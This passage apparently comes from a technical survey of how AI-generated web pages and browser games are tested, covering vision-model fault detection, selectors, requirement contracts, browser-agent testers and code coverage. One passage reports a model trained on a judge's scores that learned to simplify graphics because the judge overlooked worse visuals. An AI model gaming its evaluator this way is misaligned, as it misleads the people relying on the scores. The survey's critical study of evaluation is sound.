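The accuracy of up to 100% mentioned in the abstract was for one application. Even the overall figure of 39% overstates how well GPT-4o detects faults, because about half of the correct answers came from fault-free screenshots, which are a fifth of the set. With the best prompt, GPT-4o correctly judged 95% to 100% of those screenshots fault-free. It found 33% of the faults that made objects invisible, 30% of the distortions, 20% of the layout faults and 14% of the wrong transparencies.

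The fault-free screenshot raised median precision (the share of reported faults that were real) to 100%, from between 34% and 50% without it. But someone testing a newly generated game has no fault-free version to show the model, so the lower accuracy figures are the relevant ones. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, and newer models probably do better. Still, if a vision model reports no faults in a canvas, a tester shouldn't treat that as evidence that the canvas is drawn correctly.

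### Reading and setting internal state

Another remedy is to read the program's variables. A game that draws its score on a canvas usually also stores it in a variable, which a test can read before and after an action. This is easy if the prompt asks the model for a function that returns the current state. Without such a function, the tester has to find the variables in the code, and some may be inaccessible from outside the script.

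A test can also change the variables. To check what happens when a player defeats the last enemy, it can place one weak enemy in front of the player instead of playing through the whole game. *GameGen-Verifier* (Jia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test system built around this idea. A model turns the game's written specification into small checks, each with a starting state, a short series of actions, and an expected result. The system puts the running game into the starting state, performs the actions, and judges the result from screenshots and, where possible, the variables.

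The test set was 100 browser games generated by Claude Code. Three people played each game and marked the parts of the specification that it failed. With its best underlying model, the system agreed with the majority of players on 92.2% of the parts and took 443 seconds on average. An agent that had to play its way to each situation agreed on 58.8% and took 7,356 seconds, mainly because it often couldn't reach the situation it was meant to test.

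This is a big improvement, but the 92.2% measures agreement on individual mechanics, not the share of games that are fully correct, as the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out. The system passes every part for which no check has failed. It passed everything that the people passed, and 91.2% of its passes were right. Combined with the 92.2% agreement, those figures imply that about 81% of the parts were correct, so passing every part would give about 81% agreement. They also imply that the system missed roughly 40% of the faulty parts. When the playing agent did pass a part, it was right more often, 96.8% of the time.

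Setting variables can create failures too. If a tester sets the score to 990 but forgets a separate variable for the level, the game may behave strangely in a situation no player could reach. Jia and colleagues count a check as failed if the system can't establish the starting state after several tries, which risks counting a tester's failure against the game. It would be fairer to record that part of the game as untested.

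A game's internal variables can differ from what the player sees. For example, the score may be 40 in the code and 30 on the canvas. Internal state is most useful for reaching a particular situation and explaining a failure, but the final check should still use the screen.

### Playing the game

*WebGameBench* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes roughly that approach. It contains specifications for 111 browser games, from puzzles to shooters, with an average of 36 separately observable requirements each. A coding agent builds each game as a small project, not necessarily a single file. A second agent, running GPT-5.4, then plays it in Chrome for up to two hours. The second agent may set variables to reach a rare situation, but it must confirm that the situation is real and perform the last step through normal controls. If it can't confirm the situation, it doesn't count the requirement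 as failed.

The playing agent labels a game excellent if it meets the main requirements reliably, usable if the main path works despite lesser faults, and otherwise unusable. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 14 configurations tested, with 76.9% of its games at least usable but only 20.2% excellent. Across all configurations, about 75% of games were usable at the two easier difficulty levels, 52.1% at the third and 12.6% at the hardest. The levels depend mostly on how complicated the rules are. These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

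A response probe would miss many of the faults because the controls still respond. For example, an UNO-style card game accepts illegal plays and doesn't end when a player runs out of cards, and a Tetris clone keeps the player on the same level after they reach the target score.

For canvas, You et al. tell the agent that "a reaction is insufficient" and that the effect must also occur where the player clicked. This catches a common canvas fault, in which the script calculates click positions for one canvas size while the page displays another, so a click on one square of a board selects its neighbor. Comparing pixels would miss this fault because the canvas still changes after the click.

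People also played 43 of the games, with two independent tests of each. At its highest reasoning setting, the agent agreed with them on whether a game was usable in 85.0% of cases, compared with 66.7% at the medium setting. It chose the same label out of three only half the time. Most of the disagreement came from 12 games that people rated excellent and the agent rated only usable. The 20.2% is therefore probably lower than human players would give, while the usable rate is more trustworthy.

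An agent also needs input actions that suit the application. In *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) test small games with an agent that can move the mouse, press key combinations and wait for a set time, as well as click and type. A judge compares screenshots taken before and after each step. When they used the judge's scores to train a model, it learned to simplify the graphics, because the judge overlooked worse visuals when the controls worked better, so they added a penalty for pages that looked worse than a reference.

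A person can play the game instead, and may notice that a jump feels late or that the game is impossible to win. Rašić's *Vibecode Benchmarks* collects strategy games, Minesweeper clones, block-building worlds and flight simulators written by dozens of models, with entries up to September 2026. Anyone can open and play them, but the collection gives no scores, and two visitors may explore different parts of the same game. To produce a result that others can check, a player needs to work from a list of things to try and record what happens after each one.

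## Testing required behaviour when the interface is not known in advance

A person who reads "delete Coffee" on such a list can find the right button on almost any expense tracker. A test script needs a selector, an expression that picks out one element of the page, and a tester who writes the script before the page exists has to guess what will match. Playwright offers several ways to select the same button:

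```js
// 1. position and class name
page.locator("#expenses li:nth-child(3) .delete-btn")

// 2. a test identifier that the prompt prescribed
page.getByTestId("delete-coffee")

// 3. the text of the row and the role of the control
page.getByRole("listitem").filter({ hasText: "Coffee" })
    .getByRole("button", { name: /delete|remove/i })
```

The first selector works only if the model chose the names "expenses" and "delete-btn". It also relies on Coffee being the third row, so it would delete Lunch on a tracker that lists the newest expense first.

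FrontendBench, a 2025 benchmark, uses fixed scripts. It pairs each of its 148 prompts with a test and runs the test in a sandbox, according to a summary in *WebUIProof* (2026). Fixed scripts are fast and repeatable, but *WebRISE* (2026) objects that they often depend on selectors or entry points specific to one implementation.

### Prescribing names in the prompt

A prompt can specify names in advance, such as a test identifier for every "Delete" button. The second selector then works on any page that uses the specified names.

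Tasks that specify test identifiers are less realistic, because people who want an expense tracker don't specify them. *The Agents on Rails Files* (Dementyev and Turner, 2026) describes a benchmark for coding agents that changed its approach for this reason. In the first two stages, the instructions specify how the code must connect to the tests, so ordinary tests are enough. In the third, some tasks describe a whole application only as a product, so the testers have to work from outside, through a browser or web requests, and accept any valid interface.

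Prescribed names can also reveal requirements. A model can infer from an identifier such as "empty-form-error" that submitting an empty form should produce an error. Another problem is that a model that builds a working "Delete" button but omits its identifier fails every test that relies on that identifier. Recording the omission as a naming failure at least distinguishes it from a broken button.

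### Selecting by label and role

The third selector uses what the page presents to users. An accessibility role is the kind of control that the browser reports to screen readers and similar software, such as "button" or "list item". An ordinary HTML button has its role automatically. This selector still works if the model changes the class names, the layout or the order of the rows, and the prompt doesn't have to mention testing.

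Finding elements by their role and text label is less reliable than using an agreed identifier. The test finds nothing if the model used a trash-can icon without a text label, or put the expenses in a table, whose rows have a different role from the one specified in the test. Models also make buttons out of plain page elements with a click handler, and these have no role unless the model adds one. A missing role is a fault for screen-reader users, but it doesn't mean the tracker can't delete expenses.

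### Writing the script after the page

The tester can also write the script after the page is built, using the page's code. *InterWebCoder* (Xiao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with element identifiers agreed in advance to produce training data. A browser agent first carries out a task on a real website, and the system turns the recording into a specification. Each step of the specification lists an action, an identifier for the element, any text to type and the changes that should follow. A model builds a self-contained page with those identifiers. A model then writes a test script from the specification and the relevant parts of the page's code.

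They measured how often the page and the script passed together on 249 tasks:

| Script writer has the page's code | System repairs failures | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 15.66% |
| Yes | No | 28.92% |
| No | Yes | 89.56% |
| Yes | Yes | 91.16% |

Without either aid, 210 pairs failed, even though the page and the script came from the same specification. A failed script doesn't prove that the application is broken, because the script itself may be wrong. Fixed rules assign some failures to the page or the script. The page is at fault if a required identifier is missing or appears twice, or if an element is hidden after the earlier steps have succeeded. The script is at fault if it tries to choose an option from something that isn't a menu. The rules attributed 67 of the failures to the page and 44 to the script. They left the other 99 undecided, and when the system makes repairs,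 it passes such cases to a language model.

The 91.16% measures agreement between page and script, not correctness. The system may change either one until the test passes. That is reasonable for producing training data but not for evaluation, where a tester can't repair the page and shouldn't let a model change an expected value. If the script expects 12.00 and the page shows 16.50, changing the script to expect 16.50 hides the fault.

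A script written from the page's code can also repeat the code's faults. AI Blindspots' *Black Box Testing*, a note from March 2025, reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to remove duplication between the code and its tests. In the tracker, a script could do this by calling the page's own `shown()` function to calculate the expected total, so only the selectors should come from the code.

Scripts are attractive mainly because they are fast. Xiao and colleagues had a browser agent check 102 websites. The agent took 214 seconds per sample and succeeded only 65.8% of the time. Scripts cut the time by more than 97%.

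### Matching recorded actions

In some benchmarks, a model rebuilds an existing page, so the tester can record what happens on the original. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents WebIGBench, which does this for 103 pages from real websites. People wrote a task for each page in plain language. A browser agent carried it out on the original, and the system recorded 871 actions in all, with a screenshot after each.

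The same agent then follows the same instructions on the generated page. It may need extra steps or take them in a different order, so a language model compares the two recordings by meaning. For each action on the original, the model picks the best counterpart on the copy or marks the action as unmatched. "Click Delete beside Coffee" can match "click the trash can in the Coffee row", even if the two actions share no selector. The model's matches agreed closely with people's, with a chance-corrected score (kappa) of 0.853 out of 1.

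This method needs an original, which a request for a new expense tracker doesn't provide. A match also shows only that the agent could take a step, not that the step had the right result. Wu and colleagues compare the screenshots of matched actions, but a wrong number, such as "16.50" instead of "12.00", would barely affect a similarity score because it changes only a few pixels.

### When one failure spoils the steps after it

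The tracker test consists of six actions: three additions, a filter, a deletion and a return to the full list. Suppose that only the filter is broken. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rendering-in-the-Loop*, replay a recorded sequence on a generated page and skip everything after the first failed action. Their interaction score is:

- interaction score = successful actions ÷ all actions

The tracker with the broken filter scores 3 out of 6, even if its "Delete" buttons work. If "Add" were broken instead, it would score 0, and if only the return to the full list were broken, it would score 5 out of 6. The score depends heavily on where the fault comes in the sequence.

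Guo and colleagues argue that after a step fails, a real user can't reach the later steps either. That's true when "Add" is broken, but when the filter is broken, a user can still delete Coffee from the full list. Their protocol makes more sense for guiding repairs, its main purpose, because the first failure is usually the one to fix first.

*Video2Code* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generates pages from videos of real ones, and a verifier repeats each action from the video on the generated page. If the verifier can't carry out a task from the current state, it reloads the page and tries again from the beginning. If the retry succeeds, testing continues from the new state. Otherwise only that task fails, and the verifier moves on to the next. Its verdicts agreed with human judgments on 96.0% of the sampled tasks.

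The retry works well for independent tasks, such as opening a menu. It helps less with the tracker because, unless the page stores the three expenses, reloading discards them and leaves no Coffee to delete. Reloading can also hide a fault. If a dialog covers the page and does not close, the reload removes it and the later tasks pass, even though a user would have been stuck.

Rebuilding the state that each step needs would be better. Before testing the deletion, the tester would add the three expenses again and turn on the filter. That requires a list of the states and the steps that connect them.

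### Writing the requirements as a contract

*WebRISE*, published in June 2026, supplies such a list for each of its 442 tasks. Every task asks for a self-contained HTML file, and its contract has four parts:

*G* = (*S*, *T*, *Φ*, *M*)

- *S* is the set of states. A state is a stable condition of the page that the tester can reproduce, so a "Saving..." message that disappears after a second isn't one.
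- *T* is the set of transitions. Each has a source state, a target state, a goal in plain language, any preconditions, and assertions about the DOM and the screenshots.
- *Φ* is the set of conditions that the assertions check.
- *M* links each requirement to the transitions and assertions that test it.

For the tracker, the states and transitions could be these:

| Transition | Source state | Goal | Target state |
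|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | S0: no expenses | Add Lunch, Bus and Coffee | S1: all three listed, total 19.50 |
| T2 | S1 | Show only Food | S2: Lunch and Coffee listed, total 16.50 |
| T3 | S2 | Show every category | S1 |
| T4 | S2 | Delete Coffee | S3: Lunch listed, total 12.00 |
| T5 | S3 | Show every category | S4: Lunch and Bus listed, total 15.00 |

T3 and T5 both clear the filter, but T3 does so without deleting anything. The benchmark's instructions for writing contracts recommend branches like this for independent functions, so that a broken "Delete" button doesn't prevent the tester from checking the filter.

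T4 in full looks like this:

```text
source:  S2 (Food filter on; Lunch and Coffee listed; total 16.50)
target:  S3 (Food filter on; Lunch listed; total 12.00)
goal:    delete the Coffee expense

DOM:     [AFTER] the expense list has no Coffee row
         [AFTER] the amount labelled as the total is 12.00
         [AFTER] the Food filter is still selected
visual:  Lunch is the only expense on the screen
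```

This transition has no preconditions because the instructions allow them only for the first transition, where the tester might require that the page has a form for adding expenses. For later transitions, restoring the source state serves the same purpose.

The user states some requirements explicitly, such as being able to delete an expense. Others are implicit, meaning that the contract's writers think any user would expect them, such as the filter staying on after a deletion. Of the 5,271 requirements in *WebRISE*, 2,995 are implicit. Many of these are probably uncontroversial, but they also depend on what people are used to. Most contributors came from a single region, and *WebRISE* warns that local conventions influenced the expectations. It therefore makes sense to score explicit and implicit requirements separately.

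The prompts for writing the contracts include the requirements but no finished page, so a page's bugs can't end up in the expected results. *WebRISE* then tests each contract on a reference page and keeps the task only if the page and the contract work together reliably. This removes contracts that no page could satisfy, but it may also remove some hard tasks, since a model has to generate a reference page that passes.

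### Running the contract

The evaluation takes the transitions one at a time:

```text
load the page, with no saved paths yet
for each transition:
    restore the source state by replaying a saved path
    if that fails: record SKIPPED and go to the next transition
    take a screenshot and check any preconditions
    if one does not hold: record FAIL and go to the next transition

    start recording changes to the DOM
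    let a browser agent pursue the goal within a fixed budget
    wait for the page to settle and take another screenshot
    check the DOM assertions against the recording
    check the visual assertions against the two screenshots

    if the agent could not finish: record BLOCKED
    else if any assertion does not hold: record FAIL
    else: record PASS and save the path to the target state
```

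The agent receives a numbered list of the page's controls, chooses one by its number, and gets a new list after every action, so it doesn't need selectors. The list also includes unusual controls, such as a plain page element with a click handler.

Each replay needs a fresh browser profile. Without one, a tracker that stores its expenses would list six instead of three after a second replay of T1.

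A language model, GPT-5-mini, judges the assertions. An [AFTER] assertion must hold in the DOM once the page has settled. A [CHANGE] assertion only has to hold at some point during the transition, so an assertion that a "Saving..." message appeared can pass even if the message is gone by the second screenshot. The visual assertions cover what the user ends up seeing. For each assertion, the model answers yes, no or uncertain, and only yes counts as a pass. This avoids giving credit for doubtful results, but a badly framed screenshot can count against the application.

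BLOCKED usually means that the page lacks a working control, though the agent may simply have missed it.

### A total that stays at 16.50

Suppose that the "Delete" button removes Coffee from the stored expenses and redraws the rows, but doesn't update the total. After T4, the page shows Lunch alone with a total of 16.50. Several plausible checks would miss this:

| Check after the click | Result |
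|---|---|
| The DOM changed | Pass |
| Coffee's row disappeared | Pass |
| "12.00" appears somewhere on the page | Pass, because Lunch cost 12.00 |
| The amount labelled as the total is 12.00 | Fail |

The second check is correct that Coffee's row disappeared, but it doesn't cover the total, which is a separate part of the page and is where the fault lies. *WebRISE* gives a similar example from a shopping cart. When the user unchecks the only selected item, the checkbox changes, but the price and the checkout button stay the same.

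*WebRISE* turns the outcomes into three scores:

- state reachability = states reached ÷ all states
- transition validity = transitions passed ÷ all transitions
- requirement coverage = requirements whose checks all pass ÷ all requirements

The initial state counts as reached if its preconditions hold. Any other state counts as reached only if a transition leading to it has passed. In the faulty tracker, T4 fails, so the system has no saved path to S3 and skips T5. Three of the five transitions pass, for a validity of 60%, and three of the five states, also 60%, count as reached.

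Requirement coverage depends on which checks belong to each requirement:

| Requirement | Kind | What the contract checks | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user can add expenses | Explicit | List after T1 | Yes |
| The user can filter by category | Explicit | List after T2 and T3 | Yes |
| The user can delete an expense | Explicit | List after T4 | Yes |
| The total is the sum of the entries shown | Explicit | Total after every transition | No |
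| The filter stays on after a deletion | Implicit | Filter after T4 | Yes |
| A deleted expense doesn't come back | Implicit | List after T5 | No (skipped) |

The tracker satisfies four of the six requirements, or 67%. Its explicit coverage is 75% and its implicit coverage is 50%.

The last requirement fails only because the system skipped T5. A user who cleared the filter would see Lunch and Bus with the correct total of 15.00, because clearing it redraws the whole page. According to *WebRISE*, the four outcomes prevent a single early fault from counting repeatedly. This is true of the diagnosis, which lists T5 as skipped rather than failed, but a skipped transition lowers the scores as much as a failed one. The counts (three passed, one failed, one skipped) therefore describe this tracker better than 60% does.

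### How well models met the contracts

GPT-5.5 did best of the 14 models tested, with 65.6% transition validity and 66.3% requirement coverage. These figures date from June 2026, so they are a poor guide to what the models released since then can do.

GPT-5.5 got these scores when its prompt included a video demonstration. *WebRISE* made the videos from transitions in the contracts, so they showed the model some of the behavior the test would check. Given only a text description, GPT-5.5 had a transition validity of 60.3%, which is probably the better estimate for an ordinary request. In that setting, it satisfied 71.1% of the explicit requirements but only 55.3% of the implicit ones.

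*WebRISE* examined the failures of GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 more closely and found that the most common problem was incorrect state or logic. In one course registration page, Carol and Dave are first and second on a waiting list. When Carol cancels, the page removes her but leaves Dave in second place. The controls work, and a test that only checks whether Carol was removed would pass.

### Planting faults to test the tests

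A contract can have gaps too, and a page that passes doesn't reveal them. To look for gaps, a tester can take a page that passes every transition, plant one known fault in it and run the evaluation again. Repeating this with different faults gives a detection rate:

- detection rate = planted faults detected ÷ all planted faults

*WebRISE* planted 25 faults related to state. It compared its contracts with the checkpoints of an earlier benchmark, WebGen-Bench, where an agent performs an action and checks for an expected result.

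| Evaluation | What counts as detecting a fault | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Any transition that doesn't pass | 16 of 25 |
| Checkpoints, broad criterion | Any answer other than yes | 8 of 25 |
| Checkpoints, strict criterion | At least one no | 1 of 25 |

The contracts detected 16 cases, and every checkpoint passed in 13 of them. In one, a prize wheel kept only the latest prize in its list of winnings. In another, editing one saved link corrupted the addresses of the others. The case most similar to the tracker was a poll that confirmed a vote without increasing the count.

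The contracts detected 16 of the 25 faults (64%), but with so small a sample, the true rate for faults like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 80%. Their 16 to 8 lead over the checkpoints under the broad criterion is also less clear than it looks. The two methods had only three detections in common, so the contracts alone detected 13 faults and the checkpoints alone detected five. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about one time in ten. The contracts' lead under the strict criterion is much too large to be chance, but that criterion counts only a clear no as a detection.

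The nine misses are more than a third of the faults. *WebRISE* doesn't break them down, but likely causes are that no transition reached the fault, the assertions didn't cover the part of the page that was wrong, or the judge accepted a wrong result. Using both methods would have flagged 21 of the 25 faults, which is a good reason to add a few plain checkpoints to a contract.

Some of those flags could be false alarms. If the agent makes a mistake on an unrelated step, the transition doesn't pass, and the planted fault counts as detected. A fair test would also run each method on the unchanged pages several times and report how often it flags them.

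The detection rate also depends on which faults are chosen. In a separate comparison of judge models, *WebRISE* used 100 pairs of pages, each with one sound page and one containing a planted fault, and GPT-5-mini detected 95 of the faults. The paper doesn't explain why this is so much higher than 64%, but the faults may have been easier to detect. Some faults are also debatable. One of the 25 was a calculator that updated its result as the user typed instead of waiting for a click, which many people would prefer.

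Dementyev and Turner include UI mutation testing among their techniques for evaluating applications whose code the testers have never seen. Mutation testing in general means making small, deliberate changes to a program to see which ones the tests detect. When the interface isn't known in advance, harmless changes are as useful as harmful ones, because the evaluation should also accept every valid version of the page. For the tracker, a tester could try these:

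| Change to a correct tracker | Right verdict |
|---|---|
| "Delete" doesn't update the total | Fail |
| "Delete" applies the filtered position to the full list | Fail |
| Clearing the filter brings Coffee back | Fail |
| "Delete" becomes "Remove" | Pass |
| The filter buttons become a drop-down menu | Pass |
| The newest expense appears first | Pass |

If the evaluation passes one of the first three versions, the contract probably needs another assertion. If it fails one of the last three, the test depends on a detail the user never asked for. When a browser agent does the testing, each version needs several runs because the agent may take a different route each time.

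## Browser agents as testers

A browser agent tests the expense tracker by repeating a short loop. It observes the page, chooses one action, carries it out in a real browser and records the result. Part of a test might go like this:

```text
observe:  Lunch, Bus and Coffee listed; total 19.50; buttons All, Food, Travel
choose:   show only the Food expenses
act:      click "Food"
record:   Lunch and Coffee listed; total 16.50

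observe:  a "Delete" button in each row
choose:   delete Coffee
act:      click "Delete" in the Coffee row
record:   Lunch listed; total 16.50
```

The record now contains a fault, since the total should be 12.00. The agent or a separate judge that reads the record afterwards still has to detect it.

The loop is much the same in every system, but testers give their agents very different information:

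| Input | What it adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The purpose of the application | Leaves details open, such as whether the total follows the filter |
| A checklist | Things to try and results to expect | Draws attention away from everything else |
| The source code | Features the agent hasn't found on the page | Makes an unreachable feature look finished |
| The DOM | Exact text and numbers | Includes invisible controls and omits canvas drawings |
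| Screenshots | What the user sees | Miss closed menus and anything that happens between two shots |

### Agents that follow a checklist

The simplest way to direct an agent is to give it one check at a time. WebGen-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of 101 website requests, has about 600 such checks. *WebUIProof* reports that they exercise only about half of the page elements the requests call for, while its own set of about 3,000 tests exercises 97%.

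Each *WebUIProof* test lists preconditions, a procedure and assertions. The agent sees a screenshot and numbered labels for the controls, chooses one action, and then sees the updated page. It must report within 15 steps whether the task is fully, partly or not complete.

The high coverage comes from how these tests were made. For the ordinary web pages in the benchmark, DeepSeek R1 first built a sample page. An agent then explored it, listed its elements and wrote tests for them. The models under evaluation receive this list in their instructions, so quirks of the sample page can become requirements.

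MiniAppEval, the test agent of *MiniAppBench*, has more freedom. Zhang and colleagues give it the request, the complete source code, the running page and an "evaluation reference", which lists points to check about the application's purpose, visible elements and behavior. A language model writes the reference from guidelines by human experts, and nobody edits it, so it may include things the user never asked for. Zhang and colleagues therefore instruct the agent to follow the request where the reference differs from it.

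The agent can click, type, fill in forms, wait and run JavaScript in the page. It reads the DOM, the console messages and the code, but it can't take screenshots, so it has to judge the page's appearance from the styling rules. According to the main text, it clicks and types by injecting JavaScript. An injected click reaches a button even when an invisible layer covers it, so the agent could pass a tracker whose "Delete" buttons no user can press. The prompt asks for as few steps as possible because the model can take in only a limited amount of text. Taking fewer steps saves money but makes the agent more likely to miss something.

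### What each source of evidence adds

Zhang and colleagues removed one source of evidence at a time and compared the agent's verdicts with those of experts. Accuracy was 89.62% with all the evidence, 70.66% without the source code, 66.48% without the browser and 60.12% without the reference.

The published precision and recall should show what kind of mistake the agent makes in each case. The positive class is a pass, meaning the application scores at least 0.8 out of 1 on each of three scales. Precision should therefore be the share of the agent's passes that were right, and recall the share of good applications that it passed.

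However, the two columns seem to be the wrong way round. The experts decided which applications were good, so that number shouldn't change much when the agent loses its browser. But the percentages as printed imply that good applications made up 33% of the set in the full test, 8% without the browser and 67% without the reference. With the columns swapped, the share stays between 33% and 35%. These are the counts that fit the percentages after the swap:

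| Evidence | Accuracy | Good applications that passed | Passes that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 89.62% | 52 of 62 | 52 of 61 |
| No source code | 70.66% | 18 of 55 | 18 of 30 |
| No browser | 66.48% | 8 of 62 | 8 of 15 |
| No reference | 60.12% | 51 of 57 | 51 of 110 |

Judging by the counts, each row also omits 17 to 37 of the 200 applications in the test set, so the rows don't cover exactly the same applications.

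Without the reference, the agent became too lenient. It passed almost every good application but also 59 bad ones, presumably because it lacked guidance on what to check. Without the code or the browser, it became too strict and rejected most of the good applications. Zhang and colleagues read the columns as printed and conclude the opposite, that the reference mainly improves recall while the code and the browser mainly improve precision.

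The loss from removing the code may be larger on this benchmark than on others. More than half of the benchmark consists of games and science simulations, many of which probably draw on a canvas. An agent without screenshots can follow what happens on a canvas only by reading the program's variables, and it needs the code to know their names. The agent without a browser rarely gave a score as high as 0.8, because its prompt told it to score strictly and it couldn't confirm that anything worked.

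About a third of the applications were good, so a tester that rejected every one would have been right about 66% of the time. The agent without a browser did no better, and the agent without a reference did worse.

### Exploring first and judging later

An agent told that a page should have a filter may conclude too readily that it does. Zhang and colleagues noticed this leniency on 55 graphical tasks, such as drawing a seashell icon, and tried a blind procedure in which one agent described the page without being given the request. A second model then compared the description with the request, without access to the page.

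On pages written by three models, the usual procedure wrongly passed 25 of 109 faulty pages, while the blind procedure passed only 4. But the blind procedure also rejected 22 of 56 good pages, compared with 8 for the usual one. Overall accuracy was 84.2% with the blind procedure and 80.0% with the usual one. A description written without knowing the question tends to leave out something that matters, so the blind procedure makes sense mainly when passing a faulty page is worse than rejecting a good one.

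*Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separates the two jobs differently. Its agent receives the request but no checklist, and is told to use the page and report what happens without scoring it. A judge first gives the page provisional scores based on a screenshot and the code, then revises them using the agent's report and a continuous recording of the session.

The system pauses the page while the model generates the agent's next action. Without the pause, a player's character in a game could die during the several seconds this may take. The agent also moves the mouse gradually and types at a human pace, because some controls react differently to instant input.

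The prompt includes several rules to limit wasted effort. If the page stays the same for three observations, the agent should note this and move on. It should stop repeating an action that has no new effect, and try only three to five of a group of similar elements. It also shouldn't test extreme inputs, whereas MiniAppEval is supposed to try things like submitting a task with an empty name. A tracker that accepts "abc" as an expense amount could therefore pass this evaluation and fail MiniAppEval.

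When Yang and colleagues had the judge score the page after every step instead of waiting until the end, its agreement with people's rankings fell from 61.6% to 40.6%. They argue that an early judgment influences how the judge interprets everything that follows.

One of their examples shows why playing an application is useful and why the result can be hard to interpret. A Super Mario clone appeared complete in the code, but when the agent played it, the jump was too short to clear the first gap. The game may well be at fault, but the agent's instructions suggest pressing a key several times instead of holding it down, which makes the jump shorter in many platform games. A person could check this in a few seconds by holding the key.

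### Guiding exploration with code coverage

An agent without a checklist needs some other way to know when it has seen enough. In *WebCraftBench*, Liu and colleagues use code coverage, a measure of how much of the program has run:

1. A tool called Istanbul adds a counter to every JavaScript statement in the application. This step is called instrumentation. It failed for only 7 of 6,273 applications, which the agent then explored without guidance.
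2. The agent explores the page as a software tester. It reads a simplified DOM, and after each action it sees only what changed. It has no access to the source code or the acceptance criteria.
3. After each action, the system checks whether any new code ran. If three actions in a row add nothing, a second model reads the unexecuted code and suggests in plain language what to try.
4. The agent continues until it decides that it has finished or reaches 100 steps. It then summarizes what it did and what failed.
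5. The system merges equivalent pages. It removes scripts, styling and changeable attributes from each recorded page, replaces clock times with placeholders, and treats pages that are then identical as one state.
6. It links the states by the actions that lead from one to another. Separate judges use this map to find their way around the full record.

In the tracker, the agent might add and delete expenses for several steps without using the filter, so the function that sets the filter would still have a count of zero. After three unproductive actions, the second model could suggest looking for a way to show a single category.

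Merging keeps the map small. If the agent turns the Food filter on and off five times, the map needs only two states, the full list and the Food list, with an action leading from each to the other. The method is less useful for canvas games, where the DOM may stay the same throughout play and every recorded page could merge into one state.

Liu and colleagues compared exploration with and without guidance on 360 applications by Claude Opus 5. They report function coverage:

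- function coverage = functions that ran at least once ÷ all functions

Guidance raised median coverage only modestly, from 91.9% to 94.3%, because the agent already reached most of the code by itself. The effect is clearer among the less explored applications, where the number with coverage below 90% fell from 139 to 99. The number below 70% hardly changed, going from 17 to 15. Liu and colleagues inspected applications in this last group and found that most had faults that blocked further exploration, such as an entry page that immediately reported an error. Low coverage can therefore be a sign of a broken application as well as a poor test.

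### Why executed code may still be wrong

Coverage measures whether code ran, not whether it did the right thing. If the tracker's "Delete" button beside Coffee removes Bus instead, the handler still runs in full and counts as covered.

Running a function once may also not be enough to expose a bug. The function that calculates the total runs, and so counts as covered, as soon as the user adds Lunch. If it ignores the filter, the total is still correct until someone selects a category. A tracker with no delete function can also reach 100% coverage, because coverage doesn't count missing code.

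Liu and colleagues use coverage to guide the agent and to measure how much of the code it has run, but not to score the application. The judges must cite evidence from the record for each verdict, such as a step, a DOM snapshot or a screenshot. When they score usability, they ignore any part of the application that the agent never tried. The acceptance criteria are stricter, because a function counts as implemented only if the record shows it working. A filter that the agent never found would therefore lower the tracker's score.

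### How testers fail

The main weakness of browser agents is that their own failures look like faults in the application. The test setup around the agent can fail too. In a study by Yang and colleagues, 856 single-file pages, about 6.8% of the total, failed at the installation stage, all because the study's own verifier timed out. Among the React projects, 79% of the failures came from problems such as two programs trying to use the same network port, and the other 21% were code errors.

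*WebUIProof* sorts the mistakes of its agent into three kinds and shows how they change with the number of steps allowed:

| Step limit | Ran out of steps | Action had no proper effect | Couldn't find the element |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.7% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 0.0% | 4.3% | 9.0% |

The percentages don't quite fit the stated sample of 100 pages, so small differences mean little. Still, giving the agent more steps solved the first problem and seems to have exposed the third. Some runs that used to end at the step limit probably now continue until the agent gives up looking.

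A tool's design can also make an action fail. In *WebUIProof*, the typing action automatically presses Enter after the text. An agent that types "Lunch" into the tracker's name field would submit the form before entering an amount. If the tracker rejects the incomplete expense, as it should, the agent may report that adding expenses doesn't work.

### Reading the code compared with using the page

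*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares the mistakes that agents and code readers make. Its WebDevJudge-Unit test set checks whether an evaluator can tell if a page can perform a particular task.

Agents that used the page had low recall, meaning they failed to confirm many of the tasks that were possible. An agent might overlook the right button, click in the wrong place or give up too early. Models that read the code had low precision, so many of the tasks they approved were ones the page couldn't perform. Code can look correct even when a small error stops it from working.

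Because the two evaluators have opposite weaknesses, combining them could help, but a simple rule mostly trades one kind of error for the other. Counting a task as possible when either evaluator approves it misses fewer possible tasks but keeps the wrong approvals of both. Requiring both to approve it reduces wrong approvals but still fails every task that the agent couldn't confirm.

Using the code and the running page in sequence seems more promising. The agent can read the code to decide where to look, as in *WebCraftBench*, and then base its verdict on the running page.

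Li and colleagues also built a testing pipeline in which one stage plans the tests, another runs them and a third turns the results into a verdict. It did no better than models that simply judged the page, because errors accumulated from stage to stage. If each stage were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time.

These are 2025 models, and newer agents are better at operating web pages, so the results are more useful for showing the two kinds of error than for predicting how often a current model makes them.

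### Finding faults without a given checklist

Testing is harder for an agent that must also decide what to test. *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 applications and the instructions used to build them. Each agent wrote a checklist and tested the application against it. The applications came from Lovable, a service that builds websites from a description, and annotators revised them until they contained enough faults.

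Here the positive class is a fault, so recall is the share of real faults that the agent found, and precision is the share of its fault reports that were right. In WebDevJudge-Unit, by contrast, low recall meant rejecting tasks that the page could perform.

Of the ten models, GPT-5.1 had the highest recall, finding 33.3% of the faults, but only 25.8% of the faults it reported were real. MiMo-V2-Flash had the highest precision, at 34.8%, and found 24.6% of the faults.

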